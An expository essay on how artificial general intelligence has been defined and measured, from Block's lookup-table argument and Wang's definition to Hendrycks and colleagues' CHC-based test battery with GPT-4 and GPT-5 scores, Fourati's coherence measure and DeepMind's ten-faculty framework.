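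Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that a machine could in principle pass a Turing test by lookup alone, but argues that physics rules this out in all but very short tests. He generously assumes that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more possible conversations than the universe has bits. A judge could therefore expose a pure lookup machine in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would need less than five minutes. Infinitely divisible matter would not help, because current physics limits the information in a region regardless of what the matter is made of.

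A table could still contain the conversations that a judge tries. Shieber deals with this by choosing the test conversations at random. If a machine handles three quarters of 100 such conversations, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible ones is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, it is about 1 in 10²⁷. A table that covered half of all possible conversations would still be far too big, so a machine that passes must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Shieber claims to have answered Block, but doesn't claim to have shown that passing the test is enough for intelligence.

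The same reasoning applies to language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the view that they approximate Block's machine, relying on superficial statistics about which words occur together. They are too small to be literal tables of conversations. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 10¹² bits. With 1,000 possible remarks per turn, a table would fill that space by the fourth turn even if each reply took only one bit.

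Size does not rule out a collection of shallow tricks, though. Block imagined a hybrid of small tables and tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA, which posed as a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father". Evidence about a model's internal computations helps here. According to *Mechanistic Indicators*, researchers who reverse-engineer these computations have made it increasingly hard to defend the view that language models rely on superficial statistics. The alternative is to judge a model by its inputs and outputs alone. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) calls this a "black-box" strategy and summarises it, "a bit crudely", as the argument that GPT-4 looks intelligent, so it is.

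### Whether performance is all that matters

Legg and Hutter agree that Block's objection applies to their measure, as it does to any test of external behaviour. They reply, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". If an absurdly large lookup table could solve a huge range of problems in many environments, it would have the ability they want to measure.

A finite table can score well on their formula even though many environments go on forever. Total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the rewards still to come must eventually become very small. Suppose a game gives at most 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. After 20 rounds, only about a millionth of the total is left, so a table that copies a good agent for 20 rounds and then does nothing loses no more than that. If the game can send back 1,000 different combinations of observation and reward each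 round, the table again needs about 10⁶⁰ entries.

Other environments give rewards more slowly, but a long enough lookup table can make the total loss across all of them as small as anyone likes. Some finite table therefore scores almost as high as AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, although nobody could write this table because nobody can compute what AIXI would do. Legg and Hutter's reply is consistent as long as they accept that a lookup table could be close to the most intelligent agent possible.

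The table does worse if rewards never shrink. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Kang-Sin Choi uses arithmetic to show why. A Chinese speaker can be asked to add any two numbers, and no finite book can list the answers to infinitely many questions. To answer them all, the book has to contain a method for addition. Any finite table would eventually fail in an environment that kept presenting new sums with the same reward for each.

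People would also fail in an environment that required endless performance, because they die. Block notes that few people could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years. A definition that requires endless performance therefore has to be based on what a person *could* do with unlimited memory and no distractions. Block argues that such a definition no longer rests on behaviour alone, because it treats the mechanism for language as separate from memory and motivation.

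Choi's own definition makes such a separation by leaving working memory out of the length of a system's description. He divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by that length. For a table, this ratio falls towards zero as entries are added. For a multiplication algorithm, it rises without limit, because the same short program handles ever longer numbers. An adder circuit is in between, since it needs about twice as many gates to handle twice as many digits. Choi concludes that the circuit doesn't know addition, even if it never makes a mistake. His definition can distinguish two systems that give identical answers over a finite range, but it doesn't require any particular algorithm.

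John Searle's objection goes further than Block's because it would apply to every program, whereas Block thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in it by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The man's answers read like a native speaker's, but he does not understand them, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters only if it changes performance somewhere, in which case their measure already counts it.

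### Limits on memory and time

A definition can exclude the table by including a limit on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon likewise require appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity".

Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If a new kind of computing removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting immensely powerful machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency an important goal for AI research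 but not part of intelligence.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by resources, but not against a fixed limit on resources, which both the rat and the human could meet. Such a limit is still useful when the argument is about imaginary machines, because it would exclude AIXI and could exclude Block's table.

The kind of limit matters, however. A memory limit rules out the table, but a limit on computing time may not, because finding one entry among 10⁶⁰ in a sorted list takes only about 200 comparisons. By contrast, a few equations describe AIXI, but no computer could finish its calculations.

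Shieber proposes that the storage a system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar condition, suggested to him by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and saw two problems. If the system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, since human brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine may qualify too. Block also calls the condition ad hoc, but Shieber defends it as a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorised its answers. That defence seems fair, since memorising is what made the machine look unintelligent.

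The condition would not exclude another of Block's examples, a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in the person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, without any exponential growth. Block thinks this computer is arguably not intelligent either, but says he lacks the space to make the case. He makes a similar suggestion about a robot that works from a description of someone's psychology. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that the suggestion about the robot went too far.

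Anyone who adds such a limit accepts Block's main point, because the definition then depends on how the system produces its behaviour. Legg and Hutter avoid this by counting the lookup table as intelligent.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has to adjust to its environment when it does not know enough to be sure of the answer and cannot work through every possibility.

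Block's table fails this definition because it already holds every answer it will need. AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it fails too because it has unlimited computing power. This fits Wang's remark that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when that works perfectly.

The definition describes the conditions under which a system works and does not name an algorithm. Wang's own design is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), but another design could work under the same conditions.

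Wang also divides definitions of AI into five kinds. He represents a person and a computer by what each perceives, the internal states it passes through and what it does. The definitions differ in which of these must be similar in the person and the computer.

| Kind | What must resemble a human | Wang's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions, as in a model of the brain | Too tied to humans, as if flying had to mean flying like a bird |
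| Behaviour | Inputs and actions, as in the Turing test | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | It is unclear why these problems need intelligence and others do not |
| Function | The way a mental function, such as learning, turns a problem into a solution | Researchers develop the functions separately and then cannot combine them |
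| Principle | The rule that leads from a whole history of experience to behaviour | Many doubt that anything so complicated has a simple explanation |

Capability definitions are close to task-based ones, and function definitions are close to cognitive ones. Structure definitions are based on mechanism. Wang classifies both his own work and Hutter's theory of AIXI as principle definitions, although he and Hutter make different assumptions about computing resources.

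Wang thinks that building a machine to fit one of the five approaches may bring no progress towards another, though some researchers hope the approaches will eventually fit together. The choice of approach also affects whether "superintelligence" makes sense. Under a capability definition, machines can keep solving more problems until they are far more intelligent than people. Under a principle definition, Wang argues, a machine may solve some problems better than people do, but it still follows principles that people understand.

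Wang's definition has drawn several published commentaries. Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Their change would address a gap in the definition, because a system could keep adapting under difficult conditions and achieve very little. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, praises Wang's argument but describes the definition as one that comes with a particular research project, NARS, and his title makes clear that he wants a broader one. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls the definition "highly compact" and qualifies "adaptation" in his title as "discretionarily constrained".

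Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, Wang's short definition does not give a score. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) treats comparison as more fundamental than measurement. It can make sense to call one system more intelligent than another even if there is no natural unit for measuring the difference.

### When a claim about architecture is a definition

People often say that some architecture, such as the transformer used in most language models, can or cannot be AGI. As with LeCun's view of language models, the claim that an architecture cannot be AGI is a prediction if the speaker would abandon it after seeing a system with that architecture succeed at everything. Otherwise, it is part of how the speaker defines AGI.

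Kriuk's claim that scale alone cannot lead to AGI contains some of both. He grants that large models cover a wide variety of tasks and calls scale "triumphant" on this point. But he requires a system to adapt without human redesign and to change its own structure to suit a problem. He writes that a transformer with 70 billion parameters does not become a decision tree when a decision tree would work better.

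If he means that the transformer will solve such problems badly, he is making a prediction that researchers can test by choosing the problems in advance. The transformer might also solve them by writing and running a decision-tree program. If he would deny that it was generally intelligent even when it solved the problems well, he is defining general intelligence by structure.

Kriuk also objects that people must still make many choices for these models, from the learning rate to the wording of a prompt. Having to rewrite a prompt for every new task would limit what the system can do by itself. Choices made before training are different. Block points out that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is its own despite the parents' efforts.

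Searle's later position is more clearly a requirement about mechanism, though it concerns understanding rather than success at tasks. He holds that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons, so perfect performance by a computer would not change his mind.

A few claims about architecture can be proved, unlike predictions or definitions. One is Choi's argument that no finite table can answer every question in arithmetic. It rules out tables for that job but leaves open which of the many possible algorithms a system should use.

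## A battery of human mental tests with a single score

A cognitive definition avoids most arguments about algorithms by listing abilities and checking a system for each one. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues (2025), defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in cognitive versatility (the breadth of its skills) and proficiency (their depth). The paper breaks this down into dozens of small tests worth 100 points altogether, and a score of 100% means AGI.

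The battery leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. It also leaves out economic value, since a product such as the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of *factor analysis*, a statistical method for explaining why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge and reading. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one. Here the correlation is 0.72 between vocabulary and knowledge, 0.63 between vocabulary and reading, and 0.56 between knowledge and reading. A single hidden quantity would explain all three correlations if it correlated 0.9 with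 vocabulary, 0.8 with knowledge and 0.7 with reading, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists call this hidden quantity a factor and name it after what the tests have in common, which here is perhaps verbal knowledge. Tests of rotating shapes in the mind correlate more with each other than with vocabulary, so they produce another factor.

The factors correlate too. For example, people with a lot of verbal knowledge also tend to be better than average at rotating shapes. A second round of factor analysis therefore gives a single factor underlying the others, called the general factor or g. The psychologist John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of such studies arranged mental abilities in three levels. Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, combined Carroll's scheme with the earlier work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. *A minimal dynamical model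 of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the combined scheme as having g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that a psychologist gives to one person at a time now follow this scheme.

Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everybody passes a test, its scores cannot correlate with anything. CHC theory could therefore miss something that every adult can do and a machine cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this with common-sense questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on a concrete floor.

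### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

One version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop smell, touch and bodily movement, combine some of the others and end up with ten. Each is worth ten points. They published these scores in October 2025 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
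| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
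| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, sums, reactions, pointing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some copies of the paper give GPT-5 58%, apparently because they award it five points for working memory instead of four.

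Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles "jagged", meaning very strong in some abilities and very weak in others. GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage. It reads, writes and calculates quickly, but its speed score is low because it handles images, sounds and a mouse pointer slowly.

### From abilities to points

On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that habit and memorised methods cannot solve. It has five parts:

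- **Deduction (2 points).** In one puzzle, everyone in a group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin is from Shanghai. Given who knows whom, the system has to name the person who is both. Scoring 86% on a collection of such puzzles, about the human level, is enough for both points.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system completes patterns from Raven's Progressive Matrices, grids of shapes with one piece missing. Two points are for puzzles shown as images and two for puzzles described in words. In each format, a score below the human median earns nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns one point, and a higher one earns two.
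- **Theory of mind (2 points).** Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. Is she likely to know that?
- **Planning (1 point).** One task is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip when only some of them have direct flights to each other.
- **Adaptation (1 point).** In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Fewer than 15 errors earn the point.

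GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning. GPT-5 lost only the adaptation point and two of the induction points. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott attribute most of the remaining weakness to perception. They report that models do worse than most people on Raven's puzzles shown as images, but that the top models score 15 to 40 points higher on text descriptions of the same puzzles and beat most people. If they are right, a model with poor vision loses points under reasoning as well as under visual processing.

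Long-term memory storage has four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one test, the tester introduces several fictional people, gives the system 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks "Who is the botanist?" In another, the system learns an arbitrary cipher and later has to encrypt a message when given only the cipher's name. It may also have to answer questions about the plot and characters of a 3,000-word story, reproduce a limerick or list 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy.

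Every memory test must finish in a new session, so the system cannot look back at the earlier conversation. The tester also turns off external tools such as internet search. Many adults would get the limerick wrong after two days but still remember the botanist. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts.

### Long context instead of lasting memory

A language model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. During a session, the model can also use whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Programmers work around the lack of lasting memory by pasting an entire codebase into the window each session.

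Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength in one ability to compensate for a weakness in another. Here the system uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They suggest that a real solution might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience.

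Their other example is a model that looks up facts because its own recall is unreliable. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of specific facts without internet access. The definition requires a rate below 5%. Searching reduces such errors, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of private experience that it can update.

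The definition is based on what a system can do, so a contortion, in which a system uses one ability to make up for a weakness in another, is a problem for it only if the contortion stops working at some point. A user who needs help with one long document may never reach that point, but a user who wants an assistant to learn a job over several months will reach it sooner. The memory tests represent the second case.

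### Models released since GPT-5

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks progress towards AGI by this definition, but the newsletter gave no new score. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from August 2025 and is weak evidence of how the best systems of late 2026 would score.

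Results from other tests cannot replace the missing ones. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. This could not raise Astra's total above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, since Hendrycks and colleagues call that test related to adaptation, where GPT-5 scored zero. But adaptation is worth only one point, and the list includes no measure of whether Astra can remember a person, such as a botanist, after 48 hours.

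In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term storage, which he thought would need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. In an undated note on a later posting of the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

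### An average that hides a zero

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia objects to adding up the scores, because the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. GPT-5's ten scores, written as fractions of the maximum, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their arithmetic mean is 0.57.

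The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero, and would be even if the other nine scores were perfect.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

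The choice of mean does not affect what counts as AGI, because under either mean a system scores 100% only with full marks in every ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accordingly treats the definition as requiring a match across the whole profile, which the 2025 systems do not achieve. The choice matters when people use the total to judge how far away AGI is, or accept a lower threshold. Under Khoja's threshold of 95%, a system could qualify with a score of 96% despite having only six points out of ten for memory storage.

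Fourati wanted a measure of progress that penalises weak abilities but does not collapse to zero. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability i. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Lowering p gives low scores more weight, and as p falls further below −1, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over all exponents from −1 to 1.

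The formula breaks down for zeros when p is negative, because it would have to divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with 0.000001. Using the copy of the paper that gives GPT-5 58%, he gets these results:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

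The 16% in the middle comes entirely from replacing the zero, since the true geometric mean is zero. It roughly halves each time the replacement Fourati picked is made a thousand times smaller. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the replacement. If the zero were kept, the exponents from −1 to 0 would contribute nothing, but GPT-5 would still get about 22% from the positive exponents.

The coherence score depends heavily on the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. This change raises the arithmetic mean by three points, to 61%, but raises the coherence score from 24% to about 55%. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 38%, well below this mediocre but more balanced successor. That ranking is reasonable for a job that depends on memory but seems wrong for most other work.

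The score also depends on how finely the theory divides the abilities. Older versions of CHC theory have one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which later versions split in two. Suppose GPT-5's zero for storage and four for retrieval were combined into a single score of two out of ten. With no zero left, the same model's arithmetic mean would rise slightly, from 57% to 61%, while its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%.

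Fourati offers evidence that his measure is closer to the truth. On his measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, near the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scores 7%, near its 6% on a difficult reasoning test. But there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match. A harder set of puzzles would have given lower figures without making either model less general. The better argument for his measure, which doesn't depend on the puzzle scores, is that a plain average doesn't show how balanced a model's abilities are.

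### Disputes over the theory

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and refer readers to two critical papers from 2019, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Of the theorists CHC is named after, Carroll believed in a general factor (g) and Horn did not. Canivez has argued in several studies that g accounts for most of what intelligence tests measure reliably, leaving relatively little for the separate broad abilities. If he is right, ten equally weighted scores give a misleading picture of human intelligence.

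This criticism is less serious for the definition than it would be for a clinical test. A psychologist who reports a child's separate scores needs them to mean something beyond g. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly need a broad list of things that educated people can do, and a machine that cannot remember yesterday's conversation lacks something important however psychologists group the factors. Their definition does lose some of the authority it gets from the theory. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the psychometric literature, which already has a definition of it. Hendrycks and colleagues use that literature's list of abilities but give no points for g itself. Whether AI systems have a general factor of their own is a separate question.

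A score of 100% requires competition-level geometry, multivariable calculus and a place in the top tenth of the population on Raven's puzzles. A good lawyer who has forgotten her calculus would fall short, though nobody doubts her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. They report totals for two models but none for a person, so their results don't show how many educated adults would score 100%. Burnell and colleagues plan to compare systems with a sample of people on each of their own ten faculties.

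### Human tests given to machines

Psychologists validate a test by checking that it predicts other things about the people who take it. For example, how well a person repeats digits backwards helps predict how well they will follow a complicated argument. This link depends on what human minds have in common, so a machine's score may not mean the same thing. A calculator could be built to reverse a million digits without being able to follow an argument at all.

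Hendrycks and colleagues concede that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predict how people perform on other mental tasks, need not do the same for AI systems. They therefore treat Raven's puzzles as a measure of abstract induction, not of overall intelligence. They also test many narrow abilities directly, so they do not have to infer most of the profile from a few scores.

Direct testing reduces the problem but does not remove it. Someone who can explain one novel can usually explain another, but a model may do well on a standard set of reading questions because it has seen similar ones in training. The paper therefore requires checks for memorisation on many scores, and advises rewording questions or using similar new ones. Its Raven's puzzles are private. It also treats most datasets as evidence that a system can do a task, not as the task itself, so a model that passed every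 sample question but failed on new ones should not get the points.

The idea of judging machines by human mental tests is older than language models. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed *Psychometric AI*, the project of building systems that perform well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. In the same year Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed why the requirement to do well on all tests matters. They wrote a program of under a thousand lines that scored about as well as an average person on several published IQ tests, though it could do almost nothing else. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied a method to each.

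Under the 2025 definition, a program that solved only Raven's puzzles would get at most four points out of 100, so one narrow skill is not enough for a high score. The breadth of the tests gives less protection against a combination of narrow programs, because somebody could write a separate one for each ability and connect them with a menu. Some tests would make this difficult. Following a three-hour film takes hearing, vision and working memory together, and a long story draws on knowledge of people as well as language. If the combined programs still passed every test with new material each time, critics would have to explain what they lacked, which would return the debate to Block's argument about the machine that looks up its replies.

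### Weights, thresholds and graders

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten abilities equal weight because they did not know which ones matter most in an AI system. They say other weightings are also reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If the total left out memory storage, GPT-5 would score 63%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes such changes. Its measure of generality also starts from CHC theory, but it includes smell, touch and movement, and it moves memory and speed to a separate measure of performance. GPT-5's worst ability would not count toward its generality score.

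Some weights within the abilities look odd. Proofreading and other knowledge of English usage earn up to three points, while planning earns one. Planning counts for no more than popular culture, where one test is to supply the next word of "White Christmas". Fourati also criticises the low weight on planning and adaptation. There is no general principle for deciding how much proofreading is worth compared with planning. The weights would be easier to defend if they came from evidence about what systems need in practice.

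Thresholds also exaggerate some of the gaps. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. The definition awards two points for visual reasoning only if a model scores more than 80% there and reaches similar scores on four other tests. GPT-5 got neither point, like GPT-4. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the threshold is 90%. A model can therefore improve and still score zero, and Fourati's measure penalizes zeros most heavily.

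People grade much of the battery by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage because anyone can test a system, use the best tests available at the time and publish an estimate for others to judge, whereas a fixed dataset goes out of date and may end up in the training data. But hand grading is less precise. Two graders may disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a sketch is finished, and the published totals have no margin of error. A rise from 27% to 57% is too large to be explained by such disagreements, but a difference of one or two points between rival models would mean very little.

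### Whether outside memory counts

Many AI products can now save notes about a user and put them back into the model's context in a later session. This might let them remember a phone number or a grocery list after 48 hours. A product that passed every memory test and otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 67%, compared with GPT-5's 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues require testers to disable external tools in these tests, and they don't accept retrieval from a database as a substitute for integrated memory. Similarly, a psychologist who tests someone's memory doesn't allow a notebook. The restriction is also meant to prevent a system from getting credit for a store of information that it uses badly. For example, a model may ignore a note that says "prefers short emails", or may never have recorded that preference.

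But whether something is *external* depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A notebook is separate from the person who carries it, while a company may build a memory store into the product it sells. A system of notes would count as memory under Burnell and colleagues' definition. The 2025 definition is also not always strict about tools. It allows internet search for questions about current affairs, and it counts generating an image as an ability even though people usually need a pencil or software to show what they imagine.

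The requirement for a new session raises a similar problem, because a person never starts one. If a future model could keep months of experience in its context and use all of it reliably, it would still score zero for memory once the tester cleared that context. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the model had an enormous working memory and no long-term storage. That is a claim about how the system remembers, so their cognitive definition becomes partly a definition by mechanism. They could avoid this by testing the complete product that people use, with its notes switched on, and asking only whether it still knew who the botanist was.

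## Ten cognitive faculties compared with a human sample

Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026 tests the complete product. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system the same tasks as a large sample of people and reporting where it ranks among them in each of ten cognitive faculties. They say that earlier measures of progress towards AGI, including the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

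### Eight basic faculties

CHC theory can overlook abilities that everybody has. Burnell and colleagues also draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal such abilities. For example, people with amnesia can sometimes learn a new skill but not new facts, which suggests that these are separate kinds of learning.

The eight basic faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Perception covers images, sound and text. Generation covers text, speech, actions and internal thoughts. Language models take in text without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do, so Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Reasoning includes deduction, induction, analogy, mathematics and finding the best explanation for a set of facts.

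The work of a hotel receptionist illustrates the other five. The capacity of her *attention* is how much she can focus on at once. In selective attention, her current goal determines her focus. She concentrates on a long booking (sustained attention), ignores the lobby music (perceptual inhibition) and then turns to the next guest (attention shifting). In stimulus-driven attention, something new, such as a fire alarm, draws her focus. A system needs both kinds, because one that ignored everything unrelated to the booking would also ignore the alarm.

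*Learning* comes in six kinds. A hotel receptionist works out what makes a guest "difficult" (concept formation) and notices that coach parties arrive on Fridays (associative learning). She learns from complaints and tips (reinforcement learning), from watching a colleague (observational learning) and from practising with the booking software (procedural learning). She may pick up some Spanish (language learning). Many current systems learn only during training or from what is in their context. Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should also retain new knowledge and skills over time.

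*Memory* is the ability to retain what one has learned. Semantic memory stores common sense and specialist facts, and episodic memory stores particular events, including what someone saw and heard, where, and in what order. Procedural memory stores skills. Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as waking a hotel guest at six. Burnell and colleagues also include forgetting, because an old room price can interfere with remembering the new one. Forgetting a guest's name that one knew yesterday is a failure of memory, whereas never having taken it in is a failure of learning.

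*Metacognition* includes people's knowledge of their own limits, habits, memories and ways of learning. People also monitor themselves by judging how confident to be, how well they are learning, whether they have made a mistake and where they got a piece of information. They use this knowledge to correct errors and choose what to study. A receptionist uses metacognition when she realises she isn't sure what time the pool opens, and checks.

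The *executive functions* keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include setting goals and sticking to them, planning, suppressing a habit that no longer fits, switching between tasks, and resolving conflicts between pieces of information or between goals. They also include working memory, the ability to manipulate information internally, as in mental arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues class working memory as an executive function because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

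### Problem solving and social cognition

A system could do well on each basic faculty and still fail to combine them. For example, it might have learned a fact and be good at planning, but fail to use the fact in a plan that depends on it. Burnell and colleagues therefore add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition.

Problem solving involves understanding the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, dividing the goal into smaller ones, planning the steps and carrying them out. The types of problem solving range from mathematical and programming problems to everyday physics and scientific discovery. They also include fluid reasoning, which is close to on-the-spot reasoning in the 2025 battery. Social cognition covers reading faces and voices, working out what other people believe or want, and following social norms. It also includes social skills such as cooperation,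 negotiation, persuasion and deception, although Burnell and colleagues note that the last two could be harmful.

A system that scored well on all eight basic faculties but poorly on problem solving would probably be combining those faculties poorly. An evaluator could not detect this from the eight basic scores alone.

But a good score on a composite faculty is weaker evidence of integration, because some of its tasks need only a few faculties. A competition mathematics problem takes reasoning and knowledge but no memory of past events. A question about what a character in a story believes may take little more than reading and inference. Keeping a difficult client happy through a three-month project would use nearly all ten faculties together, but the list doesn't require any task that long. The composite faculties therefore test some combinations of faculties, but not whether a system can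 combine all of them.

### Results instead of mechanisms

Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately. They avoid the usual division into short-term and long-term memory because it describes mechanisms of the human brain, and they do not want to favour any particular design. A model that reliably used months of conversation in its context would get credit under this approach, but not under the 2025 battery.

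Reasoning is again an exception, because "automatic pattern matching" would typically not count, whatever answers it gave.

### A model together with its tools

AI products often combine a model with instructions, search, a code interpreter and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system because companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the model alone would not represent the product people use. The human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions.

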